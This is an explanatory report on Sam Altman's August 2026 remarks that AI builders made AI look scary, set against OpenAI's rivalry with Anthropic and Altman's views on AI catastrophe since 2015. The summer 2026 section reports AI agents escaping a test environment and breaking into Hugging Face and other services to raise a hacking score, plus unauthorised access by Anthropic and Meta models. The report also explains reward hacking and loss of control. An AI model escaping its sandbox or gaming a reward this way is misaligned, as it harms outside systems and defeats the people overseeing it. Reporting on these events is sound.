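# Sam Altman's August 2026 claim that the AI industry made AI look "scary" by stressing extinction and job loss

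## The people, the ideas and the situation in August 2026

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 23 August 2026 the podcaster David Senra released a long interview with him. Part of it dealt with why so many people fear or dislike artificial intelligence, and how far the people who build it are to blame. The interview came out a month after OpenAI disclosed that AI models in its own tests had broken into other companies' systems, and five days after the company announced a pause in some of its training. Altman criticized what AI leaders say in public about human extinction and job loss (risk messaging, for short).

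### Altman, Senra and the two companies

Senra is a podcaster, not a technology reporter or a critic of the industry. Since 2016 he has made *Founders*, for which he reads one business biography a week and talks about what its subject did. He has read 415 biographies, according to *How David Senra built the podcast* (Lazarus, 2026). He says his listeners include Jeff Bezos, Michael Dell and the heads of Shopify, Coinbase and Spotify. He has since started a second show under his own name, in which he has long conversations with people he calls "extreme winners".

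Senra also has an indirect link to OpenAI. He coached John Coogan, a co-host of the podcast TBPN, and persuaded a sponsor to back the show when it had fewer than 1,000 listeners. OpenAI bought TBPN in April 2026, reportedly for hundreds of millions of dollars. Senra told Lazarus that he took no equity and no cut. Senra's audience probably matters more than this connection, because Altman was talking to people who start companies or would like to. That context is relevant to his later remarks about small businesses.

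OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, both train frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. They charge people and businesses to use them, OpenAI through ChatGPT and Anthropic through Claude. Neither company lets customers download its best models, whereas most large Chinese developers release theirs as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

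Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a senior researcher at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes him as one of the industry's biggest advocates of government regulation. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that his company's new model, Mythos, posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and that banks, infrastructure and national security would be exposed if it fell into the wrong hands. He has also warned repeatedly that AI could eliminate many jobs. Altman named nobody when he criticised the industry's messaging, but many people took him to mean Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*.

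The two men had commercial reasons to needle each other. By August Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue run rate, a measure both companies like to publicise, which projects sales from a short recent period over a year. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) compared that figure with $40 billion for OpenAI. The numbers are not quite comparable. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full $100 and lists the provider's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* mentions an internal OpenAI memo that had already accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue. But the accounting explains only a small part of the gap. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) estimates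 that switching Anthropic to the narrower method would cut its figure by about 6 to 10%, which would leave it some $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both planned to sell shares to the public. Three days before the interview came out, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had given staff that timetable while the company's losses were widening. In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing the amount of safety work to do, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the biggest public stock offering ever. So when Altman criticized how the AI industry talked, he was also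 losing ground to Anthropic, the competitor best known for worrying about AI. That is a reason to check his claim, but hardly to dismiss it.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. People in the field often give a p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because people differ on what counts as catastrophe and over what period. Someone who gives 10% for extinction within a decade may well be more pessimistic than someone who gives 25% for any global disaster at any time.

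Most arguments for taking extinction seriously involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Some people aim to build it, but enough fear it that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, drew more than 50,000 signatures for what the Center for AI Safety called a moratorium on superintelligence.

Safety researchers worry most about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could happen without malice on the system's part. Developers train models by rewarding them for results, and a model can learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers intended, and alignment is the work of preventing that. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but researchers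 argue that it might become permanent in one that can outplan its overseers, because the system would have a reason to resist any correction that interfered with its goal.

A different worry is that power will become concentrated, with one company, model or small group deciding how AI is used and who benefits. This could happen even if the AI works exactly as its owners wish. SiliconANGLE reported that Altman says he fears both this and loss of control, but the two fears conflict in practice. A person who mainly fears loss of control will tend to favour a few closely watched developers and tight limits on who may use the strongest models. That is close to what a person who fears concentrated power wants to avoid.

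Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress. It can change people's opinions without changing the facts, and much of the dispute over Altman's remarks is about whether the public's unease about AI comes from framing.

### Why AI executives warn about their own products

The simplest explanation for why AI companies stress the dangers of their own products is that many of the people involved believe what they say. Altman was joking about AI ending the world long before OpenAI had anything to sell, a quip that Afifi-Sabet revisited in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (2026), and he still sounded alarmed after criticising alarm. On 2 September, ten days after Senra released the interview, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Spending is better evidence of sincerity than statements are, and by August OpenAI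 was spending some money on safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and admitted that tighter security had delayed its frontier research. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, which gave it other reasons to spend that money, so the spending supports sincerity without proving it.

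Warnings are also a way to ask for rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone lets its rivals get ahead. A government can require them all to slow down, but it is unlikely to try unless someone has convinced it of the danger. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Sceptics have long replied that established firms can afford regulation better than newcomers.

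Recruitment and retention also matter, because researchers who take catastrophe seriously would rather work for a boss who does. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost several such researchers, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who once led its mission alignment work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more would have left if the company had not paused.

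Critics also suggest a less flattering motive, publicity. Investors and customers who hear that a product might endanger the world can also infer that it is extraordinarily powerful. The suspicion is hard to test because a company could say the same thing out of candour or to sell its product. When Altman spoke to Axios in September, he also promised "much, much, much more capable models", and the release of one of them, Astra, was expected any day. It isn't clear from those words whether he was being candid, promoting the models or both.

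### The summer of 2026

Anthropic made the first shocking announcements of the year. On 7 April it revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, according to Axios, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might be close to being able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

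On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were trying to get a better score. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, counted four other affected services.

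This was a small, documented case of behaviour that safety researchers had been describing for years, mostly in hypotheticals, though it was not a full loss of control because people did stop the agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called it the first publicly known attack of its kind by an autonomous system and complained that few people seemed ready to face what it implied. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems when someone mistakenly left them connected to the internet during a test, and in early August Meta reported an intrusion by one of its models. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

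A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, and within days the count had passed 1,200. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of controlling the pace of automated AI development, a narrower request than much of the coverage suggested. As the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it asked for the ability to slow development, not for a slowdown itself. Some signatories used stronger, more frightening language. Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff at Altman's own company, OpenAI, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

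Altman supported the letter. On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

News reports tended to confuse two pauses that had different causes. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company was halting any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the breach, but OpenAI could not rule out that the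 model had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy on what to do as models grow more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating on 1 September. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

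OpenAI gave its fuller account on 18 August. The two-week pause was over by then, but a significant number of Astra workloads and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout.

The announcement also reversed the companies' usual roles. Four days earlier Anthropic, ordinarily the more cautious company in public, had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. For that week at least, OpenAI was holding work back while Anthropic carried on. Altman complained of frightening talk soon afterwards, and many people thought he had Anthropic in mind.

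Public feeling had also turned against AI for more local reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described nationwide protests in July against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) discussed the interview in the context of the same growing backlash. In the interview, on 23 August, Altman said that people building AI had made it seem "really scary" by talking about destroying the world and wiping out jobs, and that the field had explained the benefits poorly.

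## What Altman said in the interview

That complaint was a small part of a conversation that ran for more than an hour. Altman made his case about messaging in scattered remarks as he answered questions about software companies, his own working habits, computing power and safety. Judging by the order of topics in Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up, he talked about the slow pace of change near the start and reached safety and small businesses only after long stretches on products and computing.

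Altman thinks that AI is arriving slowly enough for people to adjust, and that fear of losing control of it could leave a few companies in control. He thinks the industry has been promoting that fear when it should have been offering people more say over their own lives.

### Slower than he expected

Senra raised the question of pace by quoting an earlier guest, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Lütke had predicted that every business would be up for grabs in 2026, and had said that he rebuilt Shopify from scratch at night to see what an AI-native version would look like. Altman thought many software businesses were up for grabs, but not every business, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, the fullest English account of the interview. He expects people to care more about things like sports teams,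 so he thought some businesses might even become harder to compete with because they have nothing to do with AI.

Altman had reason to be careful about dates, because he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business almost at once when OpenAI released it in 2023, and it didn't. "The economy just has so much inertia," he told Senra. People keep buying from the same company and using their tools in the same way, he said. He compared them to Blockbuster customers, who kept visiting the video rental chain's shops after Netflix had begun posting DVDs to people's homes. Gizmodo highlighted his remark that changing behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize". SiliconANGLE also reported a more practical explanation, which is that a company has to change its software, data access rules, compliance processes, budget and employees' responsibilities before it can make much use of a new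 model.

Altman offered himself as an example. He could hand his email to Codex, OpenAI's AI agent that writes software and can do a good deal of routine computer work, but he still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. He told Senra he would never say he likes working this way, but "by revealed preference" he apparently does. Economists use that phrase for what people's choices show about their wishes. He thought the tools were partly at fault. Around 2003 he had owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, when most of the iPhone's components already existed but nobody had yet had the idea that made them easy to use. He thinks AI is at that stage now, and he called this "mostly a product failure".

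Altman said he was grateful for the inertia because it would make the transition "smoother and slower".

This explanation works only if the delay comes from habit and clumsy products rather than from AI being less useful than its makers believe. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* took the second view. Its writer found AI writing tools too inaccurate for his own job and suspected that what Altman called inertia was a sensible response to a weak product. Altman's comparisons can't settle the matter because both involve technologies that succeeded. People were slow to leave Blockbuster, but they were also slow to buy many inventions that failed. The story about his email is better evidence, though it could support either view. Few people have easier access to Codex or a stronger reason to want it to succeed, so if he doesn't use it for his inbox, either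 the habit is very strong or the tool isn't yet good enough.

If the economy changes slowly, a warning that half of all jobs will vanish within a year is a bad forecast, whatever its effect on public opinion. That would have been a stronger objection than Altman's complaint about how frightening the warning sounds. He seems not to have connected the speed of change to that complaint, perhaps because he had just admitted to overestimating that speed himself.

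### Two fears, and how one could lead to the other

Altman told Senra that his two fears, loss of control and concentration of power, are slightly in tension. He described both outcomes as anti-human.

The accounts differ a little on what he wanted in their place. The Next Web reports that he advised the field to "say we want people deeply in control of the future", which is advice about what AI companies should tell the public. In SiliconANGLE's version, the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future", which is a view of how things should turn out. The interview was partly about messaging, so he could have meant either, and probably meant both.

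He then argued that fear of losing control could lead to the concentration of power. He said many people are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they feel a need to protect the world and conclude that society should give up a lot of liberty for safety. When Senra asked why anyone would sell AI to the public on those terms, Altman cited fear and power. He said the reasoning becomes "a way to justify a lot of power seeking behavior".

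Altman accused some people of accepting a bad bargain out of fear, which is an honest mistake, and others of using people's fear to gain power, which is not. He moved from one accusation to the other within a few sentences and did not say how many people he would put in each group. His loose wording (the reasoning "ends up kind of like" a justification) suggests he meant that people had drifted into self-serving argument more than that they had planned it.

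Altman's argument also assumes that the precautions frightened people ask for would concentrate power. Some plausibly would. A law that let only three approved companies train the strongest models would give those companies a great deal of power. A rule that restricted the largest companies most might disperse it. The argument therefore depends on which precautions he meant, and the English-language coverage doesn't report him giving an example.

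SiliconANGLE presented Altman's remark about exchanging liberty for safety as disagreement with Amodei's support for government regulation. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* went further and attributed to Altman the view that governments should not regulate AI. The two articles are probably not independent, since they share several quotations, including small oddities of wording. Neither quotes Altman mentioning governments in this part of the interview. Less than four weeks earlier, he had publicly supported the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked for the government's help, and he would be unlikely to do that if he opposed all regulation. The safer reading is that he objects to some exchanges of liberty for safety but has not said which.

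Altman still saw a need for caution. He said OpenAI had made more progress on safety than its critics expected, and he credited its practice of releasing models to real users and learning from what happened. He expected the work to get harder. He said the smartest models are now about as smart as the smartest people and will soon surpass them, so OpenAI will have to decide when to delay development. This is in tension with his fear of concentrated power, because a company that decides on its own when the world is ready for a more powerful model is exercising the kind of power he had warned about, even if it decides well.

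### The "scary" passage

Altman made the remarks that drew headlines while the two men were discussing why the public mistrusts AI. He began by defending some of that mistrust as healthy. According to the Washington Examiner, he said it is "probably a good feature of human society" that people have some inertia and some scepticism of rapid change, and that this helps in times of turmoil.

He then turned to the people building AI, beginning with "I also think". The "also" limits his claim, because it makes the industry's talk a further cause of mistrust, on top of a caution he approved of. Most headlines reported the talk and left out the caution. Free Press Journal summarised him as saying that years of warnings had left the public more frightened than informed, which is a stronger claim than the quotations in its article support.

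Windows Central printed the longest version of the passage. Altman said that many of the people building AI "have been off saying there's a 25% chance we're ...", and then say they will race ahead anyway "because otherwise those bad guys will do it first". Or, he said, they announce that AI will be terrible, that half of all jobs will go in the next year, and "we hope you are all okay". He added that "it seems really scary".

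Altman was doing impressions, so his figures are not careful quotations. The 25% does match an estimate Amodei has given of the chance that AI turns out very badly. Amodei's well-known warning about jobs also used the figure of half, but only for entry-level office jobs and over several years.

Altman mocked people for saying both that AI might destroy the world and that they will keep building it. The warning is alarming, and more so when it comes from people who plan to continue. A listener could reasonably conclude from his summary that the builders should stop racing, but Altman's conclusion was about how they talk. In the passage as printed, he did not say that the 25% estimate was too high or that the race was a mistake. The size of the communication problem depends on whether that estimate is accurate. If the chance is close to zero, people who say 25% are scaring the public for nothing,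 but if it really is 25%, a calmer message would leave the public less frightened than it ought to be.

His claim also depends on ordinary people hearing such statements and being uneasy partly because of them. He gave this as his impression and cited no survey.

Altman then admitted that the field had not "done a very good job" of explaining the benefits of AI or "how the downsides can be mitigated". The second failure is harder to fix. Explaining the benefits better is mostly a matter of communication, provided the benefits exist. But companies can't explain how they will prevent a loss of control unless someone knows how to prevent it, and researchers' methods for controlling AI systems are still unreliable. The industry's silence about mitigation may reflect a gap in knowledge more than poor public relations.

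Altman acknowledged that people had offered some answers about jobs, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work) and the idea that work will become optional. He didn't call either answer wrong, but he objected that there had been very little discussion of why people should have "more power and freedom in the world, not less".

### "Dear peasants" and the alternative

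He made the same objection at more length in a parody, which he twice warned was a caricature. According to The Next Web, he said some people in the field are in effect offering the public a cure for every disease and very cheap goods if it gives up its autonomy and its influence over the future for the sake of safety, and accepts rampant inequality. A few people would have "huge amounts of wealth and power" while the rest "just get a pretty good everything". He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and then imitated the seller: "Dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". The gifts were a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment, on the condition that "you stop complaining and we'll make all the decisions about the future".

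The parody works because the gifts are good. Most people would like a cure for cancer, yet the offer still sounds insulting, which suggests that generosity won't win people over if they have no say in the arrangement. That is plausible, though many people have accepted comfortable lives under governments and employers that gave them little say. Altman didn't name anyone who makes such an offer, and in ordinary life no AI company asks customers to surrender their influence over the future. He was giving his own view of what certain positions amount to, and people who hold them could disagree.

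The Next Web found a similar pitch in Altman's own writing. In a blog post the previous summer, he had suggested that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the electrical output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might work out how to cure cancer or give every student on Earth a tailored tutor. The criticism is partly fair, because he too has promoted AI by promising wonderful things, and he did not address the post when he mocked such promises. But the lines The Next Web quoted don't ask readers to give up anything or leave the decisions to OpenAI, and he was ridiculing promises that came with that condition.

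Altman wanted the industry to promise "more power and personal freedom" instead of this pitch, according to Free Press Journal's transcription. As an example, he said, "We are about to see the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses," and he thought AI was already helping to cause it. He said the field, including OpenAI, had not talked about this enough or built enough products to speed it up.

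This message would suit OpenAI commercially. Altman told Senra that he wants the company to be a platform, with one interface for its users and one API through which other companies build its models into their products. He thinks it should avoid competing with its customers, who would presumably include many of the new small businesses he has in mind. His prediction could still be true despite this interest, but it's unclear how much freedom a shop owner gains by depending on a model that another company owns, prices and can withdraw.

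Altman's comments on timing also seem to conflict. Early in the interview he said that everyone had been too ambitious about dates, but later he said that a record boom in small businesses was about to begin. SiliconANGLE avoided the conflict by reporting that he now expected the boom to come later than he once thought. But the words it quoted in support are about the software industry after GPT-4, not small businesses.

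Altman could reconcile the two remarks without relying on SiliconANGLE. Inertia holds back established companies because they have old systems and habits to give up, while someone starting a company this year has neither. But he attributed inertia partly to buyers. If people "keep buying from the same company", as he told Senra, a new company will struggle to win them over, however cheaply AI lets its founder set it up. He may be right that many more people are about to start businesses, but it doesn't follow that many more of those businesses will last.

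### What he said he was wrong about

Windows Central combined two separate remarks in one headline, which said Altman "just admitted he was 'wrong' about AI" and "laments that he made the tech seem 'scary'". The quotations in the article don't support the headline's suggestion that he confessed to frightening people.

When Altman said he had been wrong, he was talking about pace. Windows Central quoted him as saying he was "wrong about a few things, one of them, in terms of the speed", before he immediately turned to the economy's inertia. In Gizmodo's slightly different transcription, he said he had been wrong about the inertia itself. TweakTown quoted him as concluding that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines, even with this incredible technology". The wording differs because reporters tidied up his speech, but all three reports connect the mistake to pace. He said "a few things",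 so he may have had others in mind, but speed is the one the coverage records. The Next Web pointed out that he never said how far off he now thinks the big changes are, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he would withdraw.

When he talked about messaging, Altman said "we have not, as a field" explained AI well, and then, more bluntly, "We certainly have not done a good job". That "we" includes him, so he accepted a share of the blame for the poor explanations, though he did not say he had been "wrong". He attributed the frightening statements to "a lot of the people building AI", who had been "off saying" them. Some listeners counted him among those people, and that reading is possible, but he was plainly talking about somebody else.

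He therefore criticized his own forecasts more than his communication, and he took no responsibility for the scary talk. Windows Central's other charge, that he was blaming the public for not adopting ChatGPT, fits poorly with what he said. He called slow adoption mostly a failure of the products, used his own inbox as an example, and said he was glad of the delay.

Altman's August admission is easy to confuse with an earlier one. In May, Schwartz's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* reported that Altman had told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. "My intuitions were just off," he said. Free Press Journal brought up that remark in its article on the August interview, which adds to the confusion. The earlier admission was about jobs, while the August one was about software companies.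 Both times, Altman had expected change to come faster than it did, but he did not take back anything he had said about the danger of extinction.

### Why listeners heard Anthropic

Altman referred to "the field" and "the people building AI" and never named a company. But SiliconANGLE called his remarks about trading liberty for safety "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Amodei, and The Next Web noted that Business Insider read them the same way.

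The 25% figure and the jobs forecast pointed to Amodei for anyone who had followed his public statements, and so did a July dispute over open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly backed it. Altman argued at the time that humanity has suffered lasting harm whenever it has sacrificed freedom for security. A month later he told Senra that frightened people want to trade away liberty, returning to a theme on which OpenAI and Anthropic had just taken different sides. The two companies differ less than this suggests, because OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, although it released two smaller open-weight ones in 2025.

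The Next Web reported that in the week before the interview came out, Amodei wrote on X that marketing would not repair the industry's reputation. He said most people find the claim that AI will cure cancer a deceptive cliché, but that actually curing cancer would work. He accepted that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their promises.

That post makes Amodei a poor fit for the "dear peasants" speech, in which the seller first offers a cure for cancer. Both men disliked the promise of a cure, Amodei because companies had not kept it and Altman because of what he thought came with it. Amodei fits the remark about the 25% chance much better. Altman may have had him in mind there and a broader group in the parody, or he may have had nobody in particular in mind. The only company he explicitly criticized was OpenAI, for failing to talk about small businesses.

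## What Altman has said about AI catastrophe, 2015 to 2026

Altman was telling people to fear AI before he had an AI company. In 2015, while running Y Combinator, which invests in young start-ups, he wrote a two-part post on his personal blog. *Machine intelligence, part 1* is headed "WHY YOU SHOULD FEAR MACHINE INTELLIGENCE", and he told readers who were already afraid that they could skip it. He had planned to write only the second part, on what to do about the danger, but the people who read his drafts evidently needed convincing that the danger existed.

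### The blog post and the joke

Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This was mostly a claim about severity rather than likelihood. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen, but a virus would probably leave some people alive and a superhuman machine might not. He found it hard to believe that nobody would ever build such a machine, but he gave no odds that it would kill everyone.

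Altman argued that a machine could harm people without being evil. Developers give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success that it tries to increase. Someone might tell a program to survive and reproduce, but even without that instruction, surviving would help it achieve many other goals. It might then use up resources that people need, or remove people who were in its way, with no more malice than a person feels towards bacteria when washing their hands. He added that, as a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. This was an early description of reward hacking, and the Hugging Face breach 11 years later was a mild example of it.

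Altman would not say when any of this would happen, and thought it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it was ten years away or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that superhuman AI would be dangerous but put it out of mind because it seemed far off. He said it might not be possible for humanity to survive. One of his favourite explanations for why we see no sign of alien civilisations was that intelligent life always builds machines that wipe it out. This is bleaker than anything he attributed to other AI builders in August 2026. In the second part, he proposed that governments regulate the technology.

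The same year, Altman said on stage at a technology conference that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Journalists still repeat the joke. Shin (2023) judged that he was at least partially in jest, which seems right. Taken literally, "probably most likely" would mean a probability above 50%, far higher than the 25% he later mocked. The joke also follows the same pattern as the talk he ridiculed to Senra, in which people say that AI may destroy the world and then keep building it.

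In a less famous 2017 post called "The Merge", Altman guessed that humans might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) The good outcome, in his view, was for people to merge with machines instead. *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile Truthdig essay that draws attention to the post, argues that this would also be an extinction, because humanity as it exists now would disappear. That stretches the word, since people who merge with machines haven't died. But Altman was remarkably relaxed in 2017 about the end of the species in its present form, and he doesn't talk that way now.

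### Three statements in 2023

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman spoke to investors at a San Francisco event held by the newsletter StrictlyVC. He said the good case for AI was "just so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person", as Fortune (2023) reported. The bad case, as quoted in Truthdig's essay, was "lights out for all of us".

Four months later, on 16 May 2023, Altman was more guarded when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line from the 2015 post about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. The post is not about jobs, but Altman responded by talking about employment. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then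 said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

His proposals at that hearing were more specific than his fears. He wanted a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also wanted safety standards, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape into the wild.

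Two weeks after avoiding the word "extinction" in the Senate, Altman signed a statement that used it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, noted that even business leaders at the front of the AI boom were among those giving the warning. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy. Its brevity allowed people who agreed on little else to sign it, and Amodei signed it too. Anyone who thinks that AI leaders frightened the public with talk of extinction would have to count this statement among the main evidence.

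Altman also wrote optimistic essays about AI throughout this period. Platformer lists "Moore's Law for Everything" from 2021 and "The Intelligence Age" from 2024, and notes that such essays drew attention because he and Amodei had both spent years warning that AI could be destructive. The "lights out" remark came after the first of these essays, which is evidence against a steady shift from fear to hope.

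### The calmer year

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and require government approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz had called such a process heavy-handed, so Altman may have been rejecting only a bad version of it. But two years earlier he had asked for licensing, which is a form of advance approval.

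His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", was calmer still. He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that in some sense ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He treated that nearness, which would have been the alarming part in 2015, as mostly good news, provided that developers solved alignment first and then made the technology cheap and widely available.

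Altman was gloomier the next month on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, which reaches a far larger and less technical audience than any Senate hearing. Fortune (2025) wrote that the interview felt at times "like staring into the void", because Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about work, purpose and the pace of change before offering something more hopeful.

In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AI systems did not even seem alive and just sat there waiting. "They don't do anything unless you ask," he said, according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2025). That was a fair description of a chatbot, but within ten months OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face without being asked to. In October he described a less dramatic danger than the one in his 2015 post, telling the economist Tyler Cowen that AI persuading people by accident worried him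 more than an AI deliberately taking over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, a company statement from November 2025, opens in the same mood. It says that computers passed the Turing test, the old benchmark of whether a machine can converse like a person, and that "not much about the world changed". Further down, though, it describes the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and says the whole field might need to slow down.

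### "Very low"

In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a note on the company's goals, which TechRadar covered under the headline *"Entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The note fits the promise of personal freedom that Altman made to Senra two months later. It was about what kind of future to want and had little bearing on whether AI might kill everyone.

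On 30 July, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low" but would not give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He said that anyone who could give an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

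Here Altman objected to the 25% estimate itself, which he did not do in the Senra interview three weeks later. He thought the odds were much lower and distrusted such numbers altogether.

Someone who put the chance at 1% would presumably call it "very low" but could still reasonably support drastic precautions, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Altman was in Washington that week to discuss cybersecurity and forthcoming models with officials, and he had backed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter the day before.

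### September 2026

Altman made his "sobering" remark on 2 September at a G20 meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina. In the interview he gave there, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he also said that models were becoming superhuman in many respects and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace of OpenAI's work from then on. This remedy is voluntary and leaves OpenAI to judge its own progress.

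Altman was plainly trying not to sound like the people he had mocked. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he told Axios, adding that everything had so far gone better than people expected. He called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" on stage with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said the company wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. None of the remarks Axios quoted from his appearance there were about extinction.

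That balance became harder to keep the following week, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. On Friday 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, interviewed Altman for an hour. The magazine spread the interview over several articles during the next month, so a single warning can look like several separate ones.

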